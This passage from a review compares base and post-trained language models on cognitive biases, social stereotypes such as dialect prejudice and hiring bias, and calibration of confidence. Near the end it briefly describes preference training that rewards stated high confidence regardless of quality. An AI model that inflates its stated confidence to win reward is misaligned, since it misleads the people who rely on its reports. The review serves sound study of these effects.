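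The base models showed significant effects in 14 of 15 cases, and the chat models in 7. Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLHF respond less to wordings that bias people. The exception is changes to the middle option, which affected every chat model more than its base model.

However, the largest effects in the base models ran in the opposite direction to the human one. People are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The measure subtracts the percentage answering "Yes" to "forbid" from the percentage answering "No" to "allow", and "Yes" was always option A. A model that chose A 80% of the time regardless of the question would score 20 − 80 = −60, almost the same as Llama 2 7B. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for "A" in every model they tested, so the effect may have nearly disappeared after post-training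 more because this preference weakened than because the models' sensitivity to wording changed.

It is also unclear whether RLHF caused the changes. Solar, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B that the study does not classify as an RLHF model, scored 6.8 on the question about forbidding, −9.7 on reversed options and 17.5 on the middle option. These scores are closer to those of the chat models than to those of its base model.

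The researchers also made changes to the questions that do not affect people's answers, such as typing errors and jumbled letters inside words. These changes moved the chat models' answers more than the base models' in 23 of 29 settings, and the effects were on average 81% larger. The settings are not independent, because two of the five groups of questions contain the same 126 questions. The evidence is weakest for the 70B pair, where only 1 of 15 such effects was significant in the base model and 4 of 15 in the chat model. Even so, if a chat model changes its answer after rewording, researchers should test changes that do not affect people, such as typing errors, before calling the result a human-like bias.

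### Intuitive errors that disappeared in ChatGPT

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022, later updated with GPT-4) reported a human-like bias that became weaker with newer training. The study used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have an intuitive but wrong answer. In one version, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the subject must say when the cave was half full. The intuitive answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

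The researchers wrote 150 new problems of this kind, because the originals had probably appeared in training data. They added 50 semantic illusions, which are questions with a false assumption. For example, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" names Moses instead of Noah.

| Respondent | Intuitive errors, reflection test | Correct, reflection test | Correct, semantic illusions |
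|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% | 18% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 88% |
| People | 55% | 38% | 26% |

Written reasoning explains part of the improvement. ChatGPT usually worked through the reflection problems step by step, and when the researchers told text-davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%. But its correct answers rose only to 28%, because other mistakes replaced many of the intuitive errors. When the researchers forbade ChatGPT to explain its reasoning, the accuracy of the GPT-3.5 version did not change significantly, and the GPT-4 version still got 88% right, with 10% intuitive errors. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have seen enough similar problems in training to answer them directly, although this is less likely for the semantic illusions, which are more varied.

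The crucial comparison is between two post-trained models. The study reports that, according to OpenAI, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT is text-davinci-003 with further tuning for chat. The result is good evidence that further post-training can remove human-like errors, but it does not show what changes between a base model and its first tuned version.

### Omission and yes–no bias in moral choices

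Post-training seems to introduce a bias in how models respond to moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing over acting. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice.

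Asking about the same choice in both directions separates omission bias from a bias towards answering "no". In a hypothetical example, a model answers "no" 70% of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 60% of the time to "Should I keep quiet?". It favours reporting 30% of the time in the first wording and 60% in the second, or 45% on average, so it has a mild omission bias. It also says "no" 65% of the time overall, whereas a respondent whose choice did not depend on the wording would say "no" half the time, whatever their view of reporting. 404 Media reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in four models.

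Cheung and colleagues also tested models with different training to find the source of these biases. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the pretrained version showed neither. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, also showed neither. The pretrained version might lack the biases because the dilemmas hardly affected its answers, as with davinci. Centaur's result makes that explanation less likely, since Centaur was trained to respond to the content of experiments. The comparison suggests that the biases come from training as an assistant rather than from fine-tuning in general, but it covers only one model family.

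### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from which versions of OpenAI's models a study compares. In one study, davinci scored 0.00 on the certainty effect and text-davinci-003 scored 0.67. Hagendorff and colleagues tested models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and found that intuitive errors on the reflection test rose from under 5% in the early models to between 70% and 90% in the GPT-3 davinci family, then fell in ChatGPT. They link the rise to larger models understanding the problems better, so it may not come from tuning. Both studies found human-like errors in text-davinci-003, and errors on the reflection test fell only in later models.

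The type of task probably matters too. A judge or a program can mark a single answer to the bat problem right or wrong. The certainty effect and yes–no bias appear only when someone compares replies to two different prompts, and each reply may look sensible alone. Ordinary preference training compares answers to the same prompt, so it gives no direct signal against this kind of inconsistency.

GPT-4's results only partly fit this explanation. When the prompt included one example, Itzhak and colleagues found a certainty score of 0.20 for GPT-4, compared with 0.43 for text-davinci-003. GPT-4's score for decoys favouring the more expensive product was higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.00. On invalid arguments, which do have a correct answer, its belief score was 0.41, only slightly below the 0.47 of text-davinci-003. More recent models also show cognitive biases. A USC Libraries guide quotes a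 2025 assessment by Knipper and colleagues that found average susceptibility rates of 17.8% to 57.3%.

Some of the disagreement may come from the readout. Sharpening can change a score based on sampled answers, as in the work of Tjuatja and colleagues, but not one based on which option is most probable, so it does not explain the increases in *Instructed to Bias*. Sharpening widens the difference between two wordings when the options are close, as in the earlier example of two paraphrases. But if a typing error moves a base model's probability for one of two options from 90% to 95%, squaring and rescaling the probabilities reduces the change from 5 percentage points to about 1. A chat model can therefore be more sensitive than its base on questions where the options are close and less sensitive where one option clearly leads, without any change in its preferences.

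## Shifts in social stereotypes

A social stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are like. When researchers ask about a group directly, chat models give less stereotyped answers than models trained without human feedback. On tests that do not name the group, or leave its name ambiguous, post-training left stereotypes about as strong as before in one comparison and strengthened them in another. Researchers disagree about whether such results show that a model would treat people unfairly.

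### Explicit and indirect measures

Researchers can measure a model's stereotypes explicitly, by naming a group and asking the model about it, or indirectly, by inferring them from a task that seems to be about something else, such as sorting words or judging the writer of a sentence.

| Measure | Example | What it captures in a base model | What it captures in a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | Is "black" more related to "grenade" than "white" is? | How a questionnaire like this would continue, plus any preference for an option label | How the assistant talks about groups, including a tendency towards socially approved answers |
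| Word association | Assign "black" and "white" to "walkman" and "grenade" | Which words go together in text | The same associations, plus the assistant's interpretation of the task |
| Judgement of a speaker | Choose a job for someone who wrote this sentence | How texts describe people who write like this | The same descriptions, as far as post-training has left them in place |

An unbiased model should reject nearly all explicit stereotypes, for a score near 0%, but in a forced choice between two pairings it should pick the stereotyped one half the time.

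### Judging speakers by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave models tweets in African American English and in Standardized American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives after the two versions. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.6% after the African American English version and 0.3% after the other, the model would associate laziness with African American English.

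The study used 2,019 tweets paired with translations that kept their meaning, and another 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect. It covered 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback. The researchers also asked the models about African Americans by name. They called the stereotypes in those answers overt and the ones prompted by dialect covert. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five strongest associations for each model.

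| Model | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The adjectives come from studies in which Americans picked the words that best described various ethnic groups. The models' covert stereotypes were closest to the answers from 1933, while their overt stereotypes were closest to those from 2012. Tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text indicated that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results.

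Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When a tweet was the only evidence in a trial, they convicted its writer in 68.7% of cases if it was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in Standardized American English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standardized American English.

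To study the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. Favourability runs from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of overt stereotypes | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Favourability of overt stereotypes | 0.221 | 1.047 | Yes |
| Strength of covert stereotypes | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |
| Favourability of covert stereotypes | −1.146 | −1.029 | No |

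The gap in favourability between overt and covert stereotypes grew from about 1.4 to 2.1, almost entirely because the overt ones became more favourable. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism without removing it. They point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, so the training does not directly target this behaviour.

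The evidence for the effect of human feedback is weaker than the evidence for dialect prejudice. GPT-3 is not the true base of GPT-3.5, so differences in pretraining could have contributed to the differences between their results. With only nine prompts, the test could also have missed a modest change in the covert stereotypes. Larger models in the study showed more covert and less overt prejudice, which suggests that factors other than human feedback can also make the two diverge.

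### Word associations in Llama 3

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of the same model, Llama 3 70B. They wrote 9,232 prompts, matching the explicit and implicit versions in length, wording and content. An implicit prompt lists two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and tells the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. An explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees with such a pairing. The other words were positive or negative adjectives and terms for guilt or innocence. The table shows how often the answers linked "black", or a typically Black name, with the negative word.

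| Prompt | Base model | Chat model | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.13% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |
| Implicit, with an instruction to treat the words purely as colours | | 93.6% | 50% |
| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | | 38.5% | 50% |

The base model's explicit score may reflect random answers rather than an opinion, since a model that agreed at random would accept about half of the stereotyped statements. Its implicit score may also understate its associations. If a model always picks the stereotyped pairing when the words determine its answer, and otherwise picks at random, then the words determined 28% of the base model's answers and 83% of the chat model's. Post-training could have produced this rise by making the model attend to the task, without strengthening any association, as in the earlier example of tuning that reveals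 a cognitive bias.

Sun and colleagues propose a different mechanism. They suggest that a chat model suppresses stereotypes when it represents a prompt as being about race, but that post-training makes it less likely to do so when "black" and "white" are ambiguous. To test this on the smaller Llama 3 8B, they took the model's internal activations for these words from the implicit prompts and inserted them into another prompt, which asked whether a placeholder referred to race or colour. They then calculated

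race-blind score = rise in the probability of "color" − rise in the probability of "race"

The chat model scored 0.188 on the ordinary implicit prompts, 0.189 with the instruction about colours and −0.345 with names, so it processed the ambiguous words much as it processed explicit colours. Its base model scored between −0.04 and −0.02 on all three, leaning only slightly towards race.

The researchers then tried to make the chat model represent race. Replacing its activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial reduced it to 42.4%. Both methods worked better in early layers than in late ones.

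These interventions support the proposed mechanism, but the 8B chat model is poorly suited to testing it. It gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it lacked the contrast between explicit and implicit answers that the mechanism is meant to explain in the 70B model. The fine-tuning examples also described discrimination, such as bias in how employers enforce workplace rules, so the model may have learned to talk about unfairness as well as to read "black" as a racial term. The activation experiment avoids this problem, but it left the bias well above 50%.

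### Association and disposition

The control conditions also support a simpler reading, that the implicit test mostly measures what English speakers associate with colours. "Black" has negative senses in phrases such as "black mood" and "blacklist". The 70B chat model's score hardly changed when it was told to think only of colours, but it fell below 50% with names that indicated race. On this reading, the 91.4% score is poor evidence that the model would discriminate against a Black person.

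Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, because such an interpretation can do harm regardless of what produced the words. But an association that meets this standard doesn't establish that a model is disposed to treat people differently. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) cites several studies in which standard bias measures did not reliably predict bias in applications.

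The dialect experiments are less open to this objection because the adjectives and verdicts apply to a person. However, each trial gave the model only a tweet to judge from. Dialect might matter less if the model also had the evidence from a case file or the qualifications from a job application.

### Bias scores and temperature

Post-training can raise a bias score without changing the underlying associations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found larger gender-bias scores in their RLHF models than in context-distilled models, which had learned to answer as if a prompt had told them to be a good assistant. But when they ran the context-distilled models at a temperature of about 0.6, the scores were quite similar to the RLHF models' scores.

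They attribute this to the lower entropy of the RLHF models' answers. Suppose a sentence about a mechanic can continue with "he" or "she". A temperature of 0.6 multiplies the log-odds of "he" over "she" by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A model that gave "he" 60% would now give it 66%, and one with no preference would stay at 50%. If RLHF had removed the association between mechanics and men, the log-odds would have moved towards zero. The scores instead match those of a model at a lower temperature, which suggests that RLHF strengthened the association.

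The match is only suggestive, because two models can have similar overall scores and still differ on individual sentences. Bai and colleagues call the explanation a rough heuristic. They also think it accounts for the higher scores of their larger RLHF models, which they trained for longer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) restates the finding as a comparison with "a basic language model", alongside calibration results that the next section covers.

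Some measures count sharpening as bias by definition. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, measures bias by the entropy of the choice between two such sentences, with higher entropy meaning less bias. If the probability of one sentence rises from 60% to 66%, the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.92 bits, so the sharper model looks more biased. The measure also ignores the direction of the preference, so a model that always wrote "she" for mechanics would get the same score as one that always wrote "he".

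Sharpening at each token cannot explain the result for Llama 3 70B, because Sun and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives the same text at any temperature. Some of the model's most likely answers must therefore have changed.

### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested ten pairs of base and chat models on hiring decisions. Each model read a job's requirements and two résumés, then answered "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 such choices across 177 occupations. Unlike the dialect experiments, this test used explicit cues, with each candidate's gender, race and disability status stated in the résumé.

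The researchers estimated how much each feature changed the log-odds of selection. In the table, each value in the chat column is the base weight plus their estimated effect of post-training.

| Feature | Base models | Chat models | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
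| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Higher grades, by one standard deviation | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

Wang, Shen and Thaler conclude that post-training amplifies the advantages of female and Black candidates and the penalty for disabled candidates. This is right in absolute terms. A stated disability lowered the odds of selection by about 3% in the base models and 8% in the chat models.

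But the weights of the qualifications grew too. The base models chose almost at random, and post-training made them respond to everything in the résumé. Uniform sharpening would multiply all the weights by the same factor, and a larger share of answers based on content would do roughly the same. Multiplying by four would have given a disability weight of −0.138, further from zero than the actual −0.087. Being female was equivalent to 3.3 more months of work experience before post-training and 3.8 more after it, while having a disability was equivalent to 4.4 fewer months before and 2.6 fewer after. Most of the amplification therefore looks like greater responsiveness, with a smaller shift in favour of all three groups. The shift for gender and race is uncertain because the base weights are so small.

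This complicates Wang, Shen and Thaler's explanation for the disability penalty. They found that Olmo 3's safety training data mentions disability less often than gender or race, and that conversations advocating equal standing are 40% less common for disability than for race. That could explain why disabled candidates gained no overall advantage, but whether it explains a worsening is less clear, since the penalty shrank relative to qualifications.

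The results for race may be consistent with those of the dialect study. In past experiments, human employers gave equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, whereas the chat models favoured Black candidates by about 9%. The models were given race as a label, and the overt stereotypes that became favourable in GPT-3.5 were also measured that way. A paired hiring test that signalled race only through dialect would show whether the advantage remains without the label.

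The readout also affects how large a bias in decisions appears. Havinga tested six models built to return option probabilities for software to act on, varying only a person's gender in yes–no decisions such as those on loans and visas. Five of the six favoured women by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds, and switching the gender altered 1% to 3.5% of the top answers. In another task, one model guessed who wrote a child's phrase that gave no hint of gender. It gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named either. A small preference that is consistent across many items can therefore become a large disparity when a program always takes the most probable option.

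*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that, in a hiring task, internal signals that influence hiring rates differed between demographic groups even when the decisions did not directly show it. This difference may be harmless in the case tested but could affect the outcome for candidates closer to the hiring threshold.

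## Shifts in calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Base models are usually well calibrated on factual questions that they answer immediately, but post-training often makes them overconfident. Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training causes this overconfidence, partly because they measure confidence in different ways.

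### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The figures below are an invented example with 100 questions.

| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
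| 70–80% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each bin:

ECE = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.10

Perfect calibration gives 0. This model is overconfident, mainly because it gets a fifth of its most confident answers wrong.

Studies compute ECE in different ways. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses ten bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes an average of squared gaps, which would turn the 0.10 above into 0.0125. Comparing two models within a study is therefore safer than comparing ECE values across studies.

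A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 60% of questions and always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of 0. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), penalises this, and is 0.24 for that model. A model that is 90% confident on half the questions and 30% confident on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates, also has an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is 0.15.

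Zhu and colleagues tested eight Pythia base models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. All of them scored only slightly better than chance, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell steadily with model size because the larger models' confidence was lower and varied less. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models are more aware of what they can't do. A simpler possibility is that a model that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones gives each of the four options about 25% and is right about a quarter of the time. Good calibration at that level of accuracy isn't evidence that a model understood the questions.

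### Why predicting text can calibrate answers

The earlier argument that pretraining leaves no "easy wins" explains why the probability of a single token should be calibrated. To extend this argument to written answers, Nakkiran and colleagues define semantic calibration, which groups answers by meaning. They draw 50 answers to a question at temperature 1. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is correct. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. A semantically calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

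Suppose instead that it is right on only 60% of them. A simple correction would multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by 0.643 and rescale, which brings 70% down to 60%. The average loss on these questions would then fall by

0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. The "easy wins" assumption is that pretraining has already made any such correction the network could easily learn.

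The remaining difficulty is that a language model can't adjust whole answers directly, because it chooses one token at a time. Say that it opens with "It's" or "The", each half the time. After "It's" it goes on to the leading answer 90% of the time, and after "The" 50% of the time, which averages to 70%. To bring the total down to 60%, it must multiply the probability of each opening by

0.643 × g + (1 − g)

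where g is the chance of reaching the leading answer after that opening. After rescaling, "It's" falls from 50% to about 45% and "The" rises to about 55%, with further adjustments later in the sentence. The network can do this only if it can tell, before it has written anything, where each opening is likely to lead.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a base model should be semantically calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. They tested this on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, using grade-school mathematics problems and three styles of reply. For each combination of size and style, they trained a small LoRA add-on to state immediately what the model would end up answering. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. Prediction and calibration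 were both worst when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

### Base models, chat models and written reasoning

According to the theory, base models that answer immediately should be calibrated. Models trained by RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks need not be, because those methods do not minimise the loss the argument depends on. Models that reason before answering also need not be calibrated, because they often can't predict their conclusion before reaching it.

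Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Every prompt contained five worked examples. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence, and calibration did not visibly vary with capability. Studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in larger base models, but they measured the probabilities of single tokens. Small models may be worse at matching a letter to an option than at varying their answers when they are unsure.

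Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To separate the effects of the training stages, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, which were the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning, and one with the same tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one model family and one training recipe.

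A chat model's calibration error can also depend heavily on how it replies. On competition-level mathematics, the error of the chat model Qwen3-32B ranged from 0.077 to 0.924 across the three styles. An overconfident model's error can't exceed the share of questions it gets wrong, so 0.924 implies that the model was nearly always sure and nearly always wrong. This is a strange result for a capable model. The required style may have stopped it from working out the problems at all, so the error can't be treated as a plain measure of self-knowledge.

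Written reasoning also worsened calibration in base models, but in the opposite direction, making them underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The model's confidence in its most common answer is 60%, but that answer is correct, and if most problems look like this, the model is right almost every time. Chat models that reasoned first were underconfident on the easier problems and overconfident on the harder ones. A researcher who lets a model reason before it answers therefore can't assume that the base model's calibration carries over, or predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident.

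### Repairing confidence with temperature

The first widely cited evidence that RLHF harms calibration came from Anthropic. Kadavath and colleagues studied base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and worked examples improved calibration further. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Twenty worked examples did not fix the problem. Surveys often include similar options, such as "don't know".

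They then ran what they call a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF. Calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 95% to 76% and one of 80% to 64%.

For almost any single test, some temperature will reduce average overconfidence. The success of one temperature on three tests is more informative because sharpening would produce that result. But it doesn't show that RLHF only sharpened the model. If RLHF had also changed which answers the model preferred, adjusting the temperature could correct its confidence without changing those answers back. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

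OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the same point with a before-and-after plot. On questions from MMLU, the pretrained model's confidence closely followed its accuracy, but after post-training it no longer did. Tian and colleagues similarly report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's probabilities were generally worse calibrated after RLHF.

Choosing a temperature to calibrate a chat model normally requires questions with known answers. A researcher who has the base model but no answer key could instead pick the temperature at which the chat model is as confident, on average, as the base model. This would work only if the base model is calibrated on those questions, and only where the two models prefer the same answer. Where they disagree, the base model's confidence is in a different answer, so it can't be used to set the chat model's confidence.

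### Which stage does the harm

Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning harmed calibration and that RLHF added no significant harm, nearly the opposite of what Nakkiran and colleagues concluded.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B |
| Preference training | PPO, with LoRA | DPO |
| Confidence | Probability of one token | Share of sampled answers with the same meaning |
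| After instruction tuning | Worse than the base model | Better calibrated than after DPO |
| After preference training | No significant further change | Significantly miscalibrated |

The instruction data explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaMA on either Alpaca's machine-written answers or conversations that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project, and Alpaca harmed calibration more. They suspect that Alpaca's answers are too alike, and a map of the answers' meanings showed Alpaca's in tighter clusters, but they describe this explanation as mostly intuition.

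The number of passes over the data also mattered. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA after one pass, then quickly got worse with further passes. Alpaca pairs each instruction with a single answer, so a model trained on the same pairs three times can lower its training loss by becoming certain of those answers, while its loss on new questions may rise. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same reason for overconfidence in image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the loss on new data starts to rise. The theory predicts calibration only while the model is close to the lowest loss on the kind of question being tested, so worse calibration after repeated passes does not contradict it.

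Zhu and colleagues' finding on RLHF is weaker. To save computing power, they ran RLHF with LoRA, which limits changes to the weights. Their own instruction-tuning experiments showed that LoRA protects calibration, with extra passes often changing ECE by only about 0.001. They also started RLHF from a model that three passes over Alpaca had already made worse. Both choices could have kept RLHF from changing calibration, even if full RLHF on a better starting model would harm it.

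The two studies also measure different things. Zhu and colleagues had models predict the next token of ordinary text in one task and the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage in another. A model tuned to write like an assistant may get worse at both tasks without becoming overconfident about facts. But they found the same pattern on MMLU, where the whole answer is a single letter.

Differences in wording make the dispute look sharper than it is. Nakkiran and colleagues blame "RL instruction-tuning" in the abstract of their 2025 preprint and "instruction-tuning procedures" in the abstract of their 2026 conference version. Most of the released chat models they tested had been through several stages of tuning, so only the comparison of the three Mistral versions can separate the effects of those stages.

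In theory, training on rewards should harm calibration. Suppose a model faces many questions on which its best guess is right 60% of the time and its second guess 40% of the time. If it gives each guess at those rates, it is calibrated and is rewarded on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of questions. If it always gives its best guess, it is rewarded on 60% but appears 100% confident. The KL penalty limits this tendency, but nothing in the objective rewards calibration.

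*CATTO* (2026) describes a preference-training method that takes confidence into account. Compared with DPO, it reduced ECE by 2.22 to 7.61% on data like that used in training and by 1.46 to 10.44% on other data, and it kept or slightly improved accuracy on five multiple-choice datasets. Compared with the best-calibrated variant of DPO, the reductions in ECE were smaller, at 0.22 to 1.24% and 1.23 to 5.07% respectively. Overconfidence therefore comes from common recipes for preference training, not from learning from preferences as such.

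### Confidence that a model states

A researcher can also ask a chat model to state the probability that its answer is right. Tian and colleagues tested five chat models and compared this method with measuring confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. In one version, the model gave a single guess and its probability. In another, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess it rated most probable. The table shows ECE on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

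| Model | Agreement among samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated for every model with four guesses, but worse for both versions of Claude with one. The idea of asking for alternatives came from psychology, where considering the opposite view makes people less overconfident. Writing out a chain of reasoning first did not help.

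The comparison slightly favours stated confidence. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, since an answer with a probability of 95% will look certain, appearing in all ten, about 60% of the time. However, doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference. For Claude, the default settings also excluded the least likely tokens, which makes samples agree more often. Adjusting the temperature leaves an estimate of exactly 100% unchanged, which helps explain why it corrected these estimates less well than it had corrected Kadavath and colleagues' option probabilities. On TruthfulQA it lowered GPT-3.5's error only from 0.451 to 0.317.

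Calibration sometimes improved while confidence became less useful. On TriviaQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.071 when it stated its confidence in one guess, but a measure of accuracy among its most confident answers also fell, from 0.865 to 0.793. Some of the second drop may come from worse answers, since a single guess is often less accurate than the most common of ten samples.

The models could also choose phrases such as "almost certain" or "likely". Tian and colleagues first converted these into percentages using a survey of 123 people, which gave GPT-4 an ECE of 0.148 on SciQ. When they instead set each phrase's percentage to GPT-4's accuracy on other questions where it had used that phrase, ECE fell to 0.028. GPT-4's phrases separated more accurate answers from less accurate ones, but they did not stand for the same probabilities as they do for people. The labelled confidence scales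 common in psychology could have the same problem.

All five were chat models, so these results don't show whether post-training created the ability to state confidence or only made the answer probabilities less well calibrated. Preference training can also distort stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) found that reward models favour answers that state high confidence, whether or not the answers are good. A model trained on such rewards would learn to write "95%" more often without becoming more accurate. This could happen even if the probabilities of its answers did not change.

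### Judging an answer already given

A model's confidence can change when it has to assess an answer it has already produced. Kadavath and colleagues had base models answer a question, then showed them the answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the models gave to "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples, but reasonably calibrated with 20. Seeing five of its own answers to the same question also helped a model judge one of them, especially when the answers were short.

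The models judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models. This could happen without any bias in favor of their own work, because a model tends to produce wrong answers that it also rates as plausible, which makes its own mistakes the hardest for it to detect. A base model is also given no explicit marker of which tokens it generated, whereas a chat template labels the earlier answer as the assistant's.

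Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a chat model, state its confidence either with its answer or in a second turn. The second-turn method gave a higher ECE on SciQ and TruthfulQA whether the model gave one, two or four guesses. With one guess on SciQ, ECE rose from 0.234 to 0.340. The model may have stated more confidence in an answer because it had already given it, but the two methods also used different prompts. A cleaner test would present the same answer once as the assistant's and once as the user's.

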